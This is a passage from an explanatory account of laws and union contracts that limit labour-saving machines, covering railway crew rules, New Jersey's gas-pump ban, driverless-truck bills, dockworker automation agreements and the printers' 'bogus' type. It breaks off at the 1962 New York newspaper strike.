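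The reasons for the policy have shifted too. Singh's 1984 statement was about unemployment and weavers' trouble selling their cloth. The government's 2026 brief adds the protection of India's cultural heritage, and National Handloom Day commemorates a 1905 campaign to buy Indian goods. A fall in unemployment would weaken Singh's argument but not the one about heritage.

Indian officials now also subsidize an upgrade to the hand loom, the electronic jacquard, which uses digital controls to lift individual warp threads while the weaver works the loom. The government reports that these devices raised daily production by 55 percent and daily wages from 360 to 560 rupees, but its figures have no comparison group.

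The reservation also costs the government little. The two main support schemes for hand weavers have a combined budget of 4.05 billion rupees for 2026–27. That is about 1,150 rupees per worker, less than three days' earnings for a weaver in a workshed the government helped build. Paying weavers enough to give up the reservation willingly would cost the government far more, while power-loom owners and cloth buyers bear most of the expense of the present arrangement.

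## Laws that require a human operator, from railways to driverless vehicles

Anybody who can see a machine can count the people running it, so a staffing rule is much easier to check than India's loom rules, which require inspectors to visit workshops to see what is being woven. The owner still gets the machine's speed, power or lower fuel bills, but still has to pay the operator. American lawmakers applied such rules to trains by 1907 and to gas pumps in 1949, and states and cities have recently tried to extend them to driverless trucks and taxis.

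### Six men on an Arkansas freight train

In 1907 Arkansas made it an offense for railroads with more than 50 miles of line to run a freight train of more than 25 cars without an engineer, a fireman, a conductor and three brakemen. A 1913 law required six workers in the larger towns for switching, in which crews sort and move cars. The U.S. Supreme Court quoted both laws in a 1968 opinion.

Brakemen once climbed along the roofs of moving trains to turn the handbrake on each car. Air brakes let the engineer stop the whole train from the locomotive, and automatic couplers joined cars without a man standing between them. A lawyer defending the laws reminded the U.S. Supreme Court (1968) that the railroads had argued in 1911 that these devices made the third brakeman unnecessary. The Court had upheld the 1907 law anyway, holding that states could regulate train crews until Congress chose to do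 so.

The law cost the state little to enforce. Its text, which appears in an early Arkansas Supreme Court decision, set a fine of $100 to $500 for each short-handed train. A brakeman earned only a few dollars a day, so a railroad that ran one such train risked a fine of more than a month of his pay. The remaining crew knew who was missing, and their unions had good reason to report it.

The law also suspended its penalties during strikes by train crews. A crew of five would have been no safer during a strike, when the replacements might have little experience. Legislators may have wanted to keep freight moving in an emergency, but the exemption suggests they didn't consider a short crew an intolerable risk.

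### The fireman without a fire

The fireman on a steam locomotive fed the fire and kept up the boiler pressure, work that a diesel locomotive's engine did not need. When railroads began buying diesels in the 1930s, the firemen's union demanded that its members ride on them too, and in 1937 the railroads agreed to carry a fireman on most of them. The union argued that he could watch the track and signals and take over if the engineer fell ill. The railroads replied that on freight trains a brakeman usually rode in the cab and could do the same.

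Despite the agreement, diesels had almost entirely replaced steam by 1960. They needed less fuel and much less maintenance, and these savings made them worthwhile even with the fireman still on the payroll. A ban on diesels would have prevented all of these savings.

The railroads began trying to eliminate the fireman's job in 1959. After years of failed talks, and with a national strike about to begin, Congress passed a law in August 1963 that sent the dispute to binding arbitration. That November, 26 years after the first agreement, the arbitration board allowed railroads to eliminate up to 90 percent of firemen's jobs in freight and yard service. Long-serving firemen could generally keep working until they retired, while the newest could be let go with severance pay. The union kept fighting for the job until 1972, when it agreed to let railroads phase out most of the remaining positions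 as firemen left.

In Arkansas the award could not remove the fireman, because state law still required him. The railroads argued that the federal law overrode the state's, but lost in the Supreme Court in 1966. They then challenged the Arkansas laws as unconstitutional and won in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Arkansas, in *Chicago, Rock Island and Pacific Railroad Co. v. Hardin* (1967). The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1968, holding that it was the legislature's job to weigh the cost of the extra men against their value for safety. The Court had upheld the laws in five earlier opinions, by the count of the lawyer defending them.

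The 1907 law therefore lasted at least 61 years. Arkansas eventually repealed both laws. California voters ended their state's full-crew law in 1964, after the railroads put the question to them.

### The two-person crew rule

The average American train crew shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, an engineer to drive and a conductor to manage the train and deal with problems. Some railroads then began running trains with one person. In July 2013 a Canadian oil train with a one-person crew derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and the fires killed 47 people. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety in the United States, began studying crew size the next month.

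The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) took eleven years to adopt its train crew-size rule, according to the Eleventh Circuit's *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). The FRA proposed a two-person minimum in 2016 and dropped it in 2019, saying that accident data did not show one-person crews to be less safe. It also tried to invalidate state crew laws. Another federal appeals court threw out the 2019 decision in 2021, and the FRA issued the present rule in April 2024.

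The rule requires two crew members on most trains. Smaller railroads can use one person on trains without hazardous cargo if they notify the FRA and adopt certain safety measures. They can also continue older one-person operations, even with hazardous cargo. The largest railroads, and any railroad that wants to start carrying hazardous materials with one person, must submit a risk assessment and wait for the FRA to decide whether the plan is as safe as a two-person crew.

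Six railroads and two trade associations sued over the rule. On August 11, 2026, the Eleventh Circuit upheld it by two votes to one, so it remains in force. The BLET, the locomotive engineers' union, gave the Trump administration "full credit" for defending a rule that the previous administration had written.

The evidence that two-person crews are safer is at best suggestive. The agency cited studies of how crew members share mental work, freight trains nearly three miles long, and a rise of more than 40 percent in the rate of human-error accidents between 2013 and 2022. But most trains had two people on board throughout those years, so the increase can't have come mainly from one-person crews. Canadian investigators could not conclude that a second person would have prevented the disaster at Lac-Mégantic. The National Taxpayers Union argues in *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad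 Regulation, 2-1* that one-person crews have been operating safely and that no substantial data support the requirement.

The agency's better evidence concerns tasks that need a second person. A conductor can set handbrakes or separate cars to open a blocked road crossing while the engineer stays at the controls. One former engineer testified that his conductor saved a child on the track by running out onto the front of the locomotive to wave a warning. According to the agency, the automatic system that stops trains before a collision does not do eight of the conductor's safety tasks. Serious accidents are too rare to settle the question quickly, and the judges agreed that an agency need not wait for harm to occur before acting to prevent it.

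As in 1968, the judges asked only whether officials could reasonably think that two people are safer than one. Under that test, a staffing rule with a plausible safety purpose is hard to overturn.

The two sides also disagreed about how many jobs were at stake. The railroads said the rule's largest cost was the wages they could otherwise have saved. The FRA put the total cost at $6.6 million over ten years, and the court noted that railroads could still apply to use one-person crews. In its analysis of the 2016 proposal, the agency had estimated the net cost of employing second crew members at about $2 million over a decade, enough to pay two or three workers for that time. Such estimates imply that the rule protects very few jobs, so if it protects thousands, as the unions' support suggests, it must cost far more than the agency estimated.

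The railroads also submitted a study warning that automation could give trucking companies an advantage in labor costs. Freight could then move from trains to trucks, eliminating both crew members' jobs.

### Pumping gas in New Jersey and Oregon

New Jersey banned self-service gas stations in 1949 and Oregon did so in 1951, so an attendant had to fill the tank even though working the pump took no special skill. Both states justified the rule mainly by the risk of fire, and Oregon's statute also listed unemployment among the harms of self-service. Enforcement was easy here too, because customers who pumped their own gas did so in public.

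The fire argument was difficult to sustain after drivers in the other 48 states had pumped their own gas for decades. The jobs argument also weakened when stations couldn't find workers. Michigan Public's *Amid high gas prices, N.J. weighs lifting its self-service gas ban* (April 2022) showed a South Jersey station with cones blocking a lane. Owners had shut down some pumps because they struggled to hire attendants, according to their trade association.

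According to Cat Country 107.3's *Most NJ Residents Don’t Want to Pump their own Gas, Poll Finds*, the association's director, Sal Risalvato, predicted that self-service would save drivers at least 15 cents a gallon. Someone who bought ten gallons a week would save about $78 a year. Risalvato represented the station owners, who would pay fewer attendants and would not have to pass on the savings. Nicholas Scutari, the president of the state senate, said there was no data to show that residents would pay less, according to New Jersey Monthly's *Will We Really Have to Pump Our Own Gas in NJ?*. His opposition blocked that year's bill, even though the bill would have required most stations to keep offering full service from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m.

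In June 2026, 64 percent of New Jersey voters supported the state's ban on self-service gas and 24 percent opposed it, almost the same as in 2012, according to the FDU Poll's *NJ Voters Still Prefer Full Service at the Pumps* (2026). Support was 74 percent among women and 56 percent among men, and slightly higher among voters aged 30 and under than among those over 65. The question did not mention price, so the poll doesn't measure how many people would give up the attendant to save 15 cents a gallon. Another bill to allow self-service, which LegiPlex lists as *New Jersey Senate Bill S1047* (2026), entered the senate in January. The ban is now 77 years old, and New Jersey is still the only state with one.

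Oregon's ban on self-service gas lasted 72 years. The state relaxed it in 2015 for stations in thinly populated areas, according to Transport Topics' *New Jersey Drivers Still Don’t Want to Pump Their Own Gas*, and later suspended it during the pandemic. When legislators ended the general ban in June 2023, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New Jersey is about to be the only state where customers can’t* (2023) reported that the change would leave New Jersey as the only state with a ban. The new law still requires stations in the more populous counties to staff at least half of their pumps and charge the same price at all of them.

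Oregon probably ended its ban first because it had already made exceptions. Stations on empty highways had too few customers to justify an attendant all night, and once rural drivers were filling their own tanks, it was harder to argue that self-service was dangerous. New Jersey is small and densely populated, so few places there need such an exception. Its fuel taxes were also low until 2016, which often made gas cheaper than in neighboring states even with an attendant. In 2006 a legislator proposed a one-year trial of self-service, but the bill died without a hearing.

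Drivers seem to be the strongest supporters of New Jersey's ban on self-service gasoline. Most would rather stay in the car, so attendants have not needed a campaign like those of the ribbon weavers and shearmen, who had to persuade rulers to protect them from machines that made cloth cheaper for everyone else.

### Driverless trucks

Without the labor savings, a driverless truck benefits its owner less than a diesel locomotive did. It can still avoid some crashes and perhaps use less fuel, but much of its appeal is that it doesn't need a paid driver or a driver's legally required rest. A permanent requirement to carry a driver would therefore come close to a ban.

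In 2023 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required human drivers in heavy autonomous trucks for at least five years, by votes of 69 to 4 in the Assembly and 36 to 2 in the Senate (Transport Topics, *Newsom Vetoes Bill Requiring Human in Autonomous Trucks*). The Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, sponsored it. Technology companies and business groups opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, calling existing regulation sufficient (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV*, 2023). He vetoed a similar bill the next year.

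Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, also vetoed a bill requiring a human driver in autonomous trucks in May 2025, after it had passed the House 55 to 9 and the Senate 27 to 8. Polis warned in his veto letter that the requirement could undermine innovations that might make roads safer, according to Safety+Health's *Colorado governor vetoes bill banning driverless trucks*. In 2026, the bill's supporters proposed letting voters ban driverless trucks over 26,000 pounds, but the proposal missed a deadline in the House.

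| Place and year | What the proposal required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| California, 2023 | Human driver in heavy trucks for at least five years | Governor vetoed it |
| California, 2024 | Human operator in vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more | Governor vetoed it |
| Colorado, 2025 | Licensed driver in autonomous trucks | Governor vetoed it |
| Colorado, 2026 | Ban on driverless trucks over 26,000 pounds, if voters approved | Failed in the House |
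| Alabama, 2026 | Driver on trucks with oversized or overweight loads | Died in the legislature |
| Minnesota, 2026 | Licensed operator in the driver's seat | Still in committee in April |
| Minneapolis, 2026 | Paid monitor in driverless taxis | Mayor vetoed it; the council failed to override |

Some support for these bills came from outside unions. Alabama's transportation department asked for that state's bill, arguing that massive loads needed trained drivers, according to Land Line's *Autonomous trucks spark state-by-state fight over safety and jobs* (2026). Because the bill applied only to loads that already needed a special permit, it would have protected few jobs, which makes the safety motive easier to believe. In Missouri, supporters of a bill to allow driverless vehicles also cited safety, predicting that fewer human drivers would mean fewer crashes, while the head of the state's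 union federation warned about lost transportation and delivery jobs.

California banned heavy driverless vehicles by regulation for about a decade. Companies developed their trucks in other states, according to the Missoula Current, and the ban ended on April 28, 2026. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the rules that replaced it. A manufacturer must test heavy trucks for 500,000 miles with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one before applying to operate commercially, and must make a structured case that the truck is safe.

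The safety driver is thus a temporary requirement that the manufacturer can end by producing evidence. The same is true, in principle, of the second person on an American train. A permanent requirement makes sense as a safety measure only while the human reduces crashes. If trucks become safer without a human, the argument for protecting jobs remains and may grow stronger, since safer trucks will replace more drivers.

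The Teamsters sued over the new rules in August. In a press release (Teamsters (2026)), the union argued that driverless trucks, which can be up to 16 times heavier than driverless taxis, would increase the dangers the taxis pose, and demanded a proper study of the consequences. By then the state had approved the first heavy-truck tests, by companies including the developers Aurora and Kodiak (Lockridge (2026), *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*).

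### Robotaxis and city councils

Minneapolis council members proposed requiring driverless taxi companies, including Waymo, which was testing cars in the city, to put a human monitor in the driver's seat. They cited safety and the jobs of Uber and Lyft drivers, according to MPR News' *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions* (2026). The monitors would have earned at least the minimum wage (Rogelberg, *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the ordinance, and FOX 9's *Driverless rideshares* (2026) reported on October 15 that the council had failed to override him.

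A human monitor can take over when the software fails only if they are paying attention. In March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was streaming a television show on a phone. Because an inspector can easily see that the seat is occupied but not whether the occupant has been watching the road, requiring an operator preserves a paid job more reliably than it provides passengers with a competent backup.

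Boston's proposal was more explicitly about jobs. It would have barred driverless taxis until the city had studied their effect on current drivers, and required a human operator even after that, according to Transport Topics' *Boston Weighs Clampdown on Robotaxis in Threat to Waymo*.

Unions have done much better at stopping laws that would allow driverless vehicles. By May 2026, labor groups had blocked proposals favorable to the industry in at least eight states that year (Bloomberg Government, *Driverless Car Legalization Push Stalls*, 2026). Massachusetts dropped a clause legalizing driverless taxis from an economic development bill after meeting with labor leaders, including leaders of a union representing 70,000 app drivers (Wilkins, *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, 2026). Opposition from the mayor, the taxi lobby and unions has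 also kept Waymo out of New York City (Popa, *New York City has defeated Waymo*, 2026).

These victories needed no new law. Where existing rules assume a human driver, or leave the status of a driverless car uncertain, the company has to persuade legislators to act, while a well-organized union may only need to persuade them to wait. In California and Colorado, the unions' allies wanted a new requirement, so a single governor could stop them. Supporters of New Jersey's ban on self-service gas also have the advantage of defending an existing law.

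Taxi rides are also harder to replace with imports than ribbons were, because a ride across Manhattan has to take place in Manhattan. But the technology can still improve elsewhere. By June 2026, Waymo was operating in ten other American cities, collecting miles and safety data that it can use if New York reconsiders.

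## Dockworkers' agreements on containers and automated terminals

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) represents dockworkers at ports from Maine to Texas, and a single contract with the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU) covers every West Coast port. Neither union had laws like those that protected train crews, so both negotiated limits on machines with their employers. The ILWU gave up most of its limits in exchange for money in 1960 and agreed to automated terminals in 2008. The ILA's contract still forbids fully automated terminals until September 30, 2030.

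### Loading a ship before and after the container

Longshoremen used to move cargo piece by piece. As the U.S. Supreme Court described the work in 1980, trucks brought loose goods to the pier, where longshoremen checked and sorted them, put them on pallets and took them by forklift to the side of the ship. They lifted the goods into the hold with a sling or hook, and other members of the gang stowed them below. Unloading reversed the process. By one estimate the Court cited, a conventional ship needed seven or eight days in port, compared with 36 to 48 hours for a container ship.

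A container is a reusable metal box that a manufacturer can pack at the factory and send overseas without anyone opening it on the way. In April 1956 the trucking entrepreneur Malcolm McLean sent 58 of them from Port Newark to Houston on a converted tanker. The first crane built for containers began work in 1959 and could load a 40,000-pound box every three minutes. That was 400 tons an hour, more than forty times what an average gang of dockworkers could handle (Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller, 2013, *Estimating the effects of the container revolution on world trade*).

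The consulting firm McKinsey studied the switch to containers in Britain and Europe. In 1965 an hour of dock labor moved 1.7 tons of cargo, and with containers in 1970–71 it moved 30 tons. The labor needed to handle 1,000 tons therefore fell by 94 percent, from about 588 hours to 33. At full speed, the sixteen-ribbon loom had saved weavers almost exactly the same share of labor.

The saving in total labor was smaller. Workers still had to pack and empty the containers, but they could now do it in warehouses miles from the water, where employers didn't need to hire longshoremen. Ports also went on handling loose cargo for years. Bridgman (2021), in *Why Containerization Didn't Reduce Ocean Shipping Costs, At First*, calculated that tons per hour of labor in the port of New York and New Jersey rose by 136 percent between 1966 and 1975, after more than a decade of stagnation. The increase at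 the best terminals was far larger.

### The West Coast union sells its work rules

The ILWU had long slowed mechanization with work rules. These limited the size of each sling load, set the number of men in a gang, and required longshoremen to handle cargo again on the dock even when it arrived ready to load. Some rules were unwritten, and the union enforced them itself. Under "four-on, four-off," half of the men in the hold rested while the other half worked.

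*Mechanization on the Waterfront*, a page on the San Francisco history site FoundSF, explains why the union's president, Harry Bridges, and his colleagues gave up these rules. They had concluded that they could resist new machinery through "guerrilla warfare" for only so long before it led to a showdown. Their members also wanted pensions and health benefits. In 1957 the union informally decided to let employers buy out the rules as if they were the longshoremen's property, and the 1959 contract created a $1.5 million fund as a first payment.

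In the *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), the Pacific Maritime Association, which bargains for West Coast employers, promised the fund $5 million a year for five and a half years. With the earlier $1.5 million, the total was $29 million.

Part of the fund guaranteed longshoremen and clerks a minimum weekly income if new methods left them short of work. The guarantee did not cover work lost to a fall in trade, and if the money ran out, everyone's benefits would shrink in proportion. The rest paid for other benefits, including early retirement, which the union and the employers could jointly make compulsory. For each day of a stoppage that broke the agreement, employers could withhold up to $13,650, about one day's share of their annual payment.

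In return, employers could generally use a gang of nine for cargo moved by machine, instead of thirteen for loading by hand. An employer with a new method had to discuss staffing with the union, but the employer's number applied until the grievance process settled any disagreement. The union also promised not to use health and safety "as a gimmick."

According to FoundSF, the employers saved about $200 million over the life of the agreement, roughly seven times what they paid into the fund. Many critics inside the union accused Bridges of letting Paul St. Sure, the employers' chief negotiator, manipulate him, according to Air Freight News. Lincoln Fairley, the union's former research director, rejected the criticism. The savings suggest that the union could have asked for more, although if it had fought to keep the rules, it might have lost them and received nothing in return. The agreement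 did less for newer men, because the income guarantee covered only longshoremen and clerks who were already fully registered.

The memorandum never mentions containers, as Bridgman points out. It deals with pallets and bundled loads, and in 1960 few people expected the container to take over foreign trade. But the memorandum's clause on new methods covered any machine an employer might introduce, so the union had given up its power to delay a machine it hadn't foreseen.

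Containers' share of West Coast general cargo then rose from 17 percent in 1969 to 37 percent in 1973. In the next round of bargaining, the ILWU asked for a full week's work or pay, no further cuts in gang size and more control over container work. After a long strike, the 1972 contract added a guaranteed income plan. Bridgman's figures imply that West Coast longshoremen moved about eleven times as much cargo per hour in 1988 as in 1960, so the ports would have needed about eleven times as much cargo to provide the same hours of work.

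### Automation on the West Coast

West Coast employers won the right to introduce modern technology in 2002 and the right to automate in 2008, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *Contract Highlights*. The union received higher pay and pensions, minimum staffing at automated terminals, and maintenance work on the machines. The current contract, quoted in the association's *PMA-ILWU Contract*, still forbids the union to interfere with employers' right "to change methods of work to utilize labor-saving devices." The 1960 memorandum used nearly the same words.

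At the Long Beach Container Terminal, autonomous trucks and cranes have entirely replaced human operators, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*. The contract offered little help to longshoremen who objected to such projects, so in 2019 they opposed a permit for automation at Pier 400 in Los Angeles. The project went ahead after an appeal, during which the Pacific Maritime Association (2019) wrote to the port and traced the acceptance of new technology back to the 1960 agreement.

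When the contract came up for renewal in 2022–23, the ILWU tried to make up for what it had conceded on automation, with little success. The new deal specified how many mechanics would work at automated terminals, according to S&P Global. It also gave union members a share of a $70 million bonus for working through the pandemic, and by 2028 the longest-serving members will be able to retire on $113,000 a year. The union has continued to win good terms for its cooperation, but it can no longer block automation.

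### Royalties, guaranteed income and the fifty-mile rule

On the East Coast the ILA also took payment for containers, but it tried to keep some of the work. In 1959 employers in New York won the right to use any container "without restriction or stripping by the union." Stripping means unpacking a container. In exchange, the employers agreed to pay a royalty on containers that non-ILA workers had packed or unpacked away from the pier.

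The ILA later negotiated two more royalties, which took effect in 1971 and 1977. All three remain in the United States Maritime Alliance's *Master Contract*, the current agreement between the ILA and East and Gulf Coast employers. Each is $1 per ton on ships that carry only containers, so together they bring in $40 to $45 for a box holding 30,000 pounds of cargo. The 1960 and 1977 royalties pay for extra wage benefits, and the 1971 royalty pays for health care.

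New York employers also introduced a guaranteed annual income in 1966. They paid enrolled longshoremen for at least 1,400 hours a year, about 27 hours a week, even if there was less work. Later recruits were not eligible, so the cost fell as the older men retired.

These payments compensated longshoremen for lost work but didn't prevent the loss. In 1967 the ILA demanded that its members pack and unpack every container that crossed the piers. After a long strike, the union and the New York employers agreed on a compromise called the Rules on Containers, which other North Atlantic ports adopted.

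The Rules covered containers that somebody would otherwise pack or unpack within 50 miles of the port. ILA members had to do that work at the pier unless the cargo's owner used its own employees. A container could also pass through unopened if it was going to or from a place more than 50 miles away, or if the owner stored its contents in a local warehouse for at least 30 days. A shipping line that let anyone else do the work paid $1,000 per container. About 80 percent of containers crossed the piers intact, and longshoremen packed or unpacked the rest.

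The Rules most hurt consolidators, which combined small shipments from several customers into one container, and truckers who stopped near the port to move cargo from containers into their own vehicles. Shipping lines incurred about $47,000 in penalties over two consolidators near New York and then refused to supply either firm with containers.

The 1974 version of the Rules shows that the parties expected many attempts at evasion. If a company moved its warehouse just outside the circle to avoid the Rules, the union and the employers could agree to treat the new site as if it were inside. Shipping lines could not evade the Rules by sending containers overland to a port the Rules did not cover. Importers could not even circulate written advice on disguising a mixed shipment as a single customer's cargo.

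### The Rules on Containers in court

Federal labor law generally forbids unions from making an employer stop doing business with another company. The courts allow an exception for agreements that preserve work the union's members have traditionally done. The consolidators and truckers argued that longshoremen had never packed containers in warehouses, so the union was taking other people's work. The National Labor Relations Board, the agency that enforces the law, agreed.

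In 1980 the Supreme Court held, five to four, that the Board should have started with the work longshoremen did before containers, and then considered whether the Rules preserved some of that work under the new conditions. If the Board looked only at where the work had gone, no agreement could give longshoremen a part in loading containerized cargo. The Court also held that the Rules did not have to be "the most rational or efficient response to innovation" to be lawful.

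The Board then approved most of the Rules but objected to applying them to truckers and warehouses that had unpacked cargo near the ports before containers existed. In those cases, it reasoned, the container had eliminated the work on the dock, so the union had no work left to preserve. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1985, reasoning that unions negotiate such agreements because a machine is about to eliminate their members' work. The effect on other companies' workers, "no matter how severe," did not make the agreement unlawful if the union's aim was to protect its own members.

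The union had won under labor law, but the Rules were also subject to shipping law, which forbade shipping lines to discriminate unfairly among customers. The lines had included the Rules in their tariffs, the published terms on which they carried cargo. Under the Rules, a manufacturer with its own packing staff could send a container straight through the port, while a nearby business that relied on a consolidator could not.

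According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition* (1988), a judge at the Federal Maritime Commission, which regulates shipping lines, upheld the Rules because there was too little evidence that they had cost the complaining businesses a measurable amount of money. The commissioners reversed that decision and ordered the lines to stop enforcing the Rules. They refused to weigh longshoremen's jobs against the harm to shippers, saying they lacked the expertise and shipping law did not allow it. A federal appeals court unanimously upheld the order on August 9, 1988.

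The union asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The government replied in its brief that Congress had not let private parties repeal its laws "by mere contractual agreement." The Court declined to hear the case. In the subtitle of *Rules on Containers*, Scanlan called the outcome the "End of Twenty Years of Litigation."

The parties agreed on the Rules in 1968, but injunctions kept them from enforcing the Rules consistently until 1983. The restriction was therefore in the contract for about twenty years but consistently enforced for at most six, plus several months in 1981. The $1,000 penalty was large enough to make the shipping lines obey, but a government agency could cancel the Rules because they harmed customers who had never agreed to them.

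An appendix to the current contract still contains part of the Rules. It omits the two provisions that divided the packing work but keeps a clause prohibiting the use of false documents to evade them. The contract also indicates how the ILA lost the work. According to Article VII, the union has a chance of regaining it only with a trained workforce whose pay matches the local competition, "without any restrictive rules."

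### The 2024 strike and the contract to 2030

By 2024 the ILA was mainly trying to keep control of the machines that moved containers around the terminal. Its contract prohibited fully automated terminals and equipment, according to S&P Global (2023). That contract expired on September 30, 2024, and its members went on strike the next day.

The dockworkers returned to work after three days with a tentative agreement on wages and an extension of the old contract until January 15, 2025 (Schuler 2025, *East and Gulf Coast Ports Avoid Chaos*). Automation remained in dispute. The union had said it would not accept even semi-automated equipment (The Maritime Executive, *ILA Members Ratify 6-Year Contract with Accommodations for Technology*). It eventually compromised, and nearly 99 percent of voting members approved the new contract in February 2025 (Fortune 2025). The contract covers 24,000 container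 workers (FreightWaves, *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract*) and will raise the top hourly wage from $39 to $63 over six years.

Article XI bans "fully-automated terminals" and "fully-automated container handling equipment" for the term of the contract. It defines fully automated as "devoid of human interaction." It also bars remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, which lift containers between ship and dock.

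Under a literal reading of the definition, an employer could have one person supervise a yard full of machines and argue that the terminal was not devoid of human interaction. Much of the limit on automation therefore comes from the staffing terms. Employers may install new semi-automated yard cranes, which stack containers on the terminal, and workers may run them remotely. But an ILA member must control each container's movement when the crane serves a ship or a truck. While the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time, there must be at least one operator per crane. When it is serving only ships, the union and employers negotiate the number of operators locally.

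Cranes already in use keep their existing staffing. The employer must complete the contract's approval procedure before buying new equipment. The employer first notifies the union and negotiates locally for up to 120 days. A joint committee then has 30 days to resolve any disagreement, after which the dispute goes to an arbitrator. If each stage takes its full time, approval takes about seven months, not counting the hearing.

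Under the West Coast agreement of 1960, the employer's staffing plan applied during a dispute. On the East Coast, the old methods continue until the dispute is resolved, so delay hurts the employer rather than the union. But an arbitrator can settle the staffing terms, so the ILA cannot block a semi-automated crane indefinitely.

The union can also request an audit of new technology. A terminal that has broken the rules must pay $10,000 a day into the local royalty fund. If it refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union may withhold labor despite the contract's no-strike clause. The contract also protects clerks by requiring them to visually check every container that passes through the gate, in real time and "not from a recording," even if a computer has already recorded it.

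### Control of the ports

Bridgman attributes much of the longshoremen's success to the lack of competition between ports. A port needs deep water and a lot of capital, so a rival could not easily open one nearby. Air freight was too expensive for most goods. One union represented the workers along each coast, so a shipping line could not avoid it by moving to another port on the same coast.

This helped longshoremen keep a large part of the gains from the container. If the labor cost of handling a ton of cargo in New York is set at $100 for 1966, Bridgman's simple competitive model predicts that higher productivity would have cut it to about $42 by 1975, after adjusting for the price of goods. The actual cost was about $86. Wages per ton dropped steeply, but spending on benefits such as guaranteed income offset most of that drop. On the West Coast, the model predicts $35, and the actual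 cost was about $63. These gaps probably overstate what the unions won, because hourly pay would have risen somewhat without them.

British dockworkers had strict employment protections, but shipping lines could move to other ports. London and Liverpool lost their dominance to new container ports at Tilbury and Felixstowe, and Felixstowe lay outside the national scheme that protected registered dockers. The containerized share of British trade suitable for containers rose from about 20 percent in 1967 to about 80 percent in 1973. El-Sahli and Upward (2017) found in *Dockworkers and the introduction of containers in UK shipping* that containerization greatly reduced dock employment.

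American cargo also moved from the old piers of New York and San Francisco to Newark and Oakland, but the ILA and ILWU represented the workers at the new sites as well. If new technology lets an employer shift terminal work elsewhere, the ILA's contract still requires the employer to keep that work in the port area and give it to ILA members.

Dockworkers' control of the ports explains the high price of their cooperation better than it explains the ban on full automation. The ILWU, with one contract for the entire coast, has had at least as strong a position as the ILA, yet it agreed to automation. The Maritime Union represents workers at Australia's main container ports, but in 2015 the terminal operator Patrick replaced the drivers of its container carriers at Sydney's Port Botany with automated machines and cut about half of the dockworkers there.

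The ILA's contract has not stopped smaller cuts either. Employers removed two workers from each container gang in 1996 and another in 1998, and both reductions remain in effect. By Bridgman's figures, New York longshoremen handled nearly seven times as much cargo per hour in 1988 as in 1960. Most of the lost hours went as employers adopted a machine that the union had formally accepted in 1959.

The ILA's leaders now want to work with dockworkers in other countries. At a meeting of 1,600 delegates in Florida in July 2023, the union's president, Harold Daggett, said that dockworkers around the world were in solidarity and would "fight against automation of the maritime industry." The ribbon weavers of Augsburg and Cologne also sought allies beyond their towns, but unlike the dockworkers, they could ask an emperor to issue a decree.

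## Union agreements on computers and AI in newspapers, banks and film

American printers were bargaining over machines long before shipping containers came into use. Their union, the International Typographical Union (ITU), was founded in 1852, and by the 1960s its New York branch could decide whether a newspaper installed a computer. Bank employees in India later negotiated limits on computers, and Hollywood screenwriters and actors did the same for artificial intelligence.

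### Type that nobody printed

The Linotype, a machine that cast whole lines of metal type from a keyboard, reached newspapers around 1890. Once a printer had set an advertisement, the paper could press the type into cardboard to make a mold, called a mat. Other newspapers got copies of the mat for little or nothing and cast the advertisement from them, so their own printers lost the work of setting it.

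The International Typographical Union (ITU) persuaded publishers to have printers reset advertisements that had already been set, at their regular pay. Printers called this "setting bogus." They did it in slack periods, usually within a time limit of four days to three weeks. After the type was proofread, the printers corrected it and nearly always threw it into the "hell box" to be melted.

Like the rule that put a fireman on a diesel locomotive, this one let employers use the machine but not keep all of the savings. Bogus took only 2 to 5 percent of the printers' time, according to a 1953 U.S. Supreme Court opinion. But while there was a backlog of it, a newspaper could not reduce its workforce or turn away a suitable extra printer. The work cost about $50,000 a year at the Chicago Herald-American and about $150,000 at the New York Times. Publishers who had set the original advertisement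 saw an advantage in the rule because it gave their competitors a similar expense.

In 1947 Congress made it illegal for a union to demand pay for "services which are not performed or not to be performed." That November the American Newspaper Publishers Association, whose members had more than 90 percent of the country's newspaper circulation, filed a charge against the ITU. The association lost at the labor board, in the appeals court and, by six votes to three, in the Supreme Court. The majority concluded that Congress had meant to put only a narrow limit on featherbedding, the practice of making employers pay for unneeded labor. The printers had performed a service by setting the type, even if nobody wanted it.

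Justice Clark pointed out in his dissent that the printers would have broken the law if they had taken the money and stayed home, but were within it because they also used up the publisher's lead and machine time. "The more wasteful the practice the less effectual the statute is," he wrote. The rule continued after the case, and in 1962 resetting type from outside shops still cost New York's publishers $1.2 million a year, according to Vanity Fair's *The Long Goodbye* (2012).

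### New York printers win a veto

The New York branch of the ITU, known as Big Six, ran the composing rooms where printers set the city's newspapers, and even the foremen belonged to the union. After the Second World War, publishers in other cities brought in new equipment despite bitter strikes, but New York's publishers did so only after negotiating with the printers, according to *A Useful and Remunerative Job* (Freeman, 2021).

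In the early 1960s these publishers wanted to use more teletypesetting, in which a punched paper tape ran the Linotype in place of an operator. The Associated Press and United Press International could supply ready-made tape for stock tables. Big Six struck four newspapers on December 8, 1962, and the owners of the others locked out their workers. The dispute lasted 114 days.

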